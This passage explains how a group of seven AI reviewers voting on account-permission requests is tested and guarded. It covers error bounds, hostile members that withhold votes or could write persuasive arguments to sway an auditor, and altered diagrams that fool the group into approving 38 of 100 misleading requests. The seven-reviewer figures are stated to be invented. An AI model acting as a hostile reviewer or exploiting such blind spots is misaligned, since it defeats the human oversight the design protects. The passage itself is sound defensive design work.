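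Across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions, the audit was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The auditor recovered 65% of the outvoted correct answers in school mathematics and 82% in competition problems. When the majority was right, it kept the correct answer 97% and 92% of the time, respectively. A model that judged the complete answers side by side recovered only 7% of the outvoted correct answers in school mathematics, and it used 1,762 tokens per question compared with the auditor's 973.

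The agents ran on small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the advantage shrank as the models improved. In school mathematics, it fell from 3.3–4.1 points with the weakest model to 0.4–0.7 points with the strongest. On two sets of factual questions, no agent had given the correct answer in 83% and 76% of the cases where the majority was wrong, so choosing another agent's answer could not have corrected those mistakes. On the harder set, the agents were unanimous on 40% of the questions and were right on only 38% of those.

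An audit can't help the seven reviewers if nobody notices the missing connection. Yang and colleagues also didn't include hostile agents, which could write arguments designed to persuade the auditor.

### The seven reviewers on test

Suppose an operator wants the seven reviewers to withstand two hostile members with a threshold of five. The operator collects 500 unsafe and 500 safe requests, labelled by engineers who inspected the running system, and has the reviewers cast sealed votes on each one. The results below are invented.

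| Reviewers who err or give no usable vote | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 420 | 395 |
| One | 50 | 70 |
| Two | 20 | 23 |
| Three | 6 | 9 |
| Four | 3 | 3 |
| Five | 1 | 0 |
| Six or seven | 0 | 0 |

On average, a reviewer wrongly endorses 3.6% of the unsafe requests. If reviewers made errors independently at that rate, three or more would endorse the same unsafe request less than once in 500 requests, but here it happened ten times.

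With a threshold of five and two hostile members, three mistaken endorsements are enough for approval. At least three occurred in 10 of the 500 cases, which supports an upper bound of 3.4% on how often this happens. At an accepted risk of 5%, e is therefore 2, and a threshold of five is high enough. At an accepted risk of 1%, e rises to 4, and no workable threshold exists. If no member is hostile, approval takes five mistaken endorsements. This happened in one case, which supports an upper bound of 0.9%.

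On the safe requests, u is 2 at a risk of 5%. Meeting all of He and Yu's conditions would then take at least eleven reviewers, even if the new ones did not increase e or u. The operator keeps seven and accepts that a person will have to handle the safe requests that fail to get five endorsements. With no hostile reviewers, these are 12 in 500, or 2.4%. If two hostile reviewers withheld their votes, the share could reach 21%.

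The operator next writes 100 misleading requests, each with an altered diagram, and the group approves 38. This figure shouldn't be averaged with the others, because it shows that the group can't protect the system against a false diagram. The operator therefore adds a program that traces the account's permissions through records of the running system.

The program also helps with ordinary errors. If 200 requests arrive each week and 5% are unsafe, a failure rate of 0.9% would mean about five unsafe approvals a year. To show by votes alone that the rate is below 0.1%, the group would have to judge about 3,000 unsafe cases without a failure. If the program reliably catches nine-tenths of unsafe requests, the group's failure rate on the remaining tenth only has to be below 1%, and 300 of those harder cases without a failure would show that.

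The software refuses any request in which the program finds a breach, however the reviewers voted. It approves a request if the program finds no breach and five reviewers endorse it, unless one of these conditions applies, in which case it leaves the account unchanged and asks a person:

- The request is of a kind that the test did not cover, or the test result has expired.
- The program can't finish its check, or the diagram and the system's records disagree.
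- A reviewer that refuses names a specific fault that the software can neither confirm nor rule out.

A request with fewer than five endorsements and no proven breach also goes to a person.

The operator could send more requests to people by requiring unanimity for automatic approval. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) similarly uses test data to decide when a model judge should give no verdict, so that its error rate on the remaining cases stays below a limit. For the seven reviewers, unanimity would lower the bound on unsafe approvals only from 0.9% to 0.6%, because 500 cases can't support a smaller bound even without a failure. It would also send 21% of safe requests to a person instead of 2.4%. With these results, the operator would gain more by improving the program.

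Five reviewers endorse the request for write access because the diagram leaves out the connection. The program finds the connection in the system's records, so the software refuses the request. If the program had read the same diagram, it would have found no breach either, and the account would have write access.
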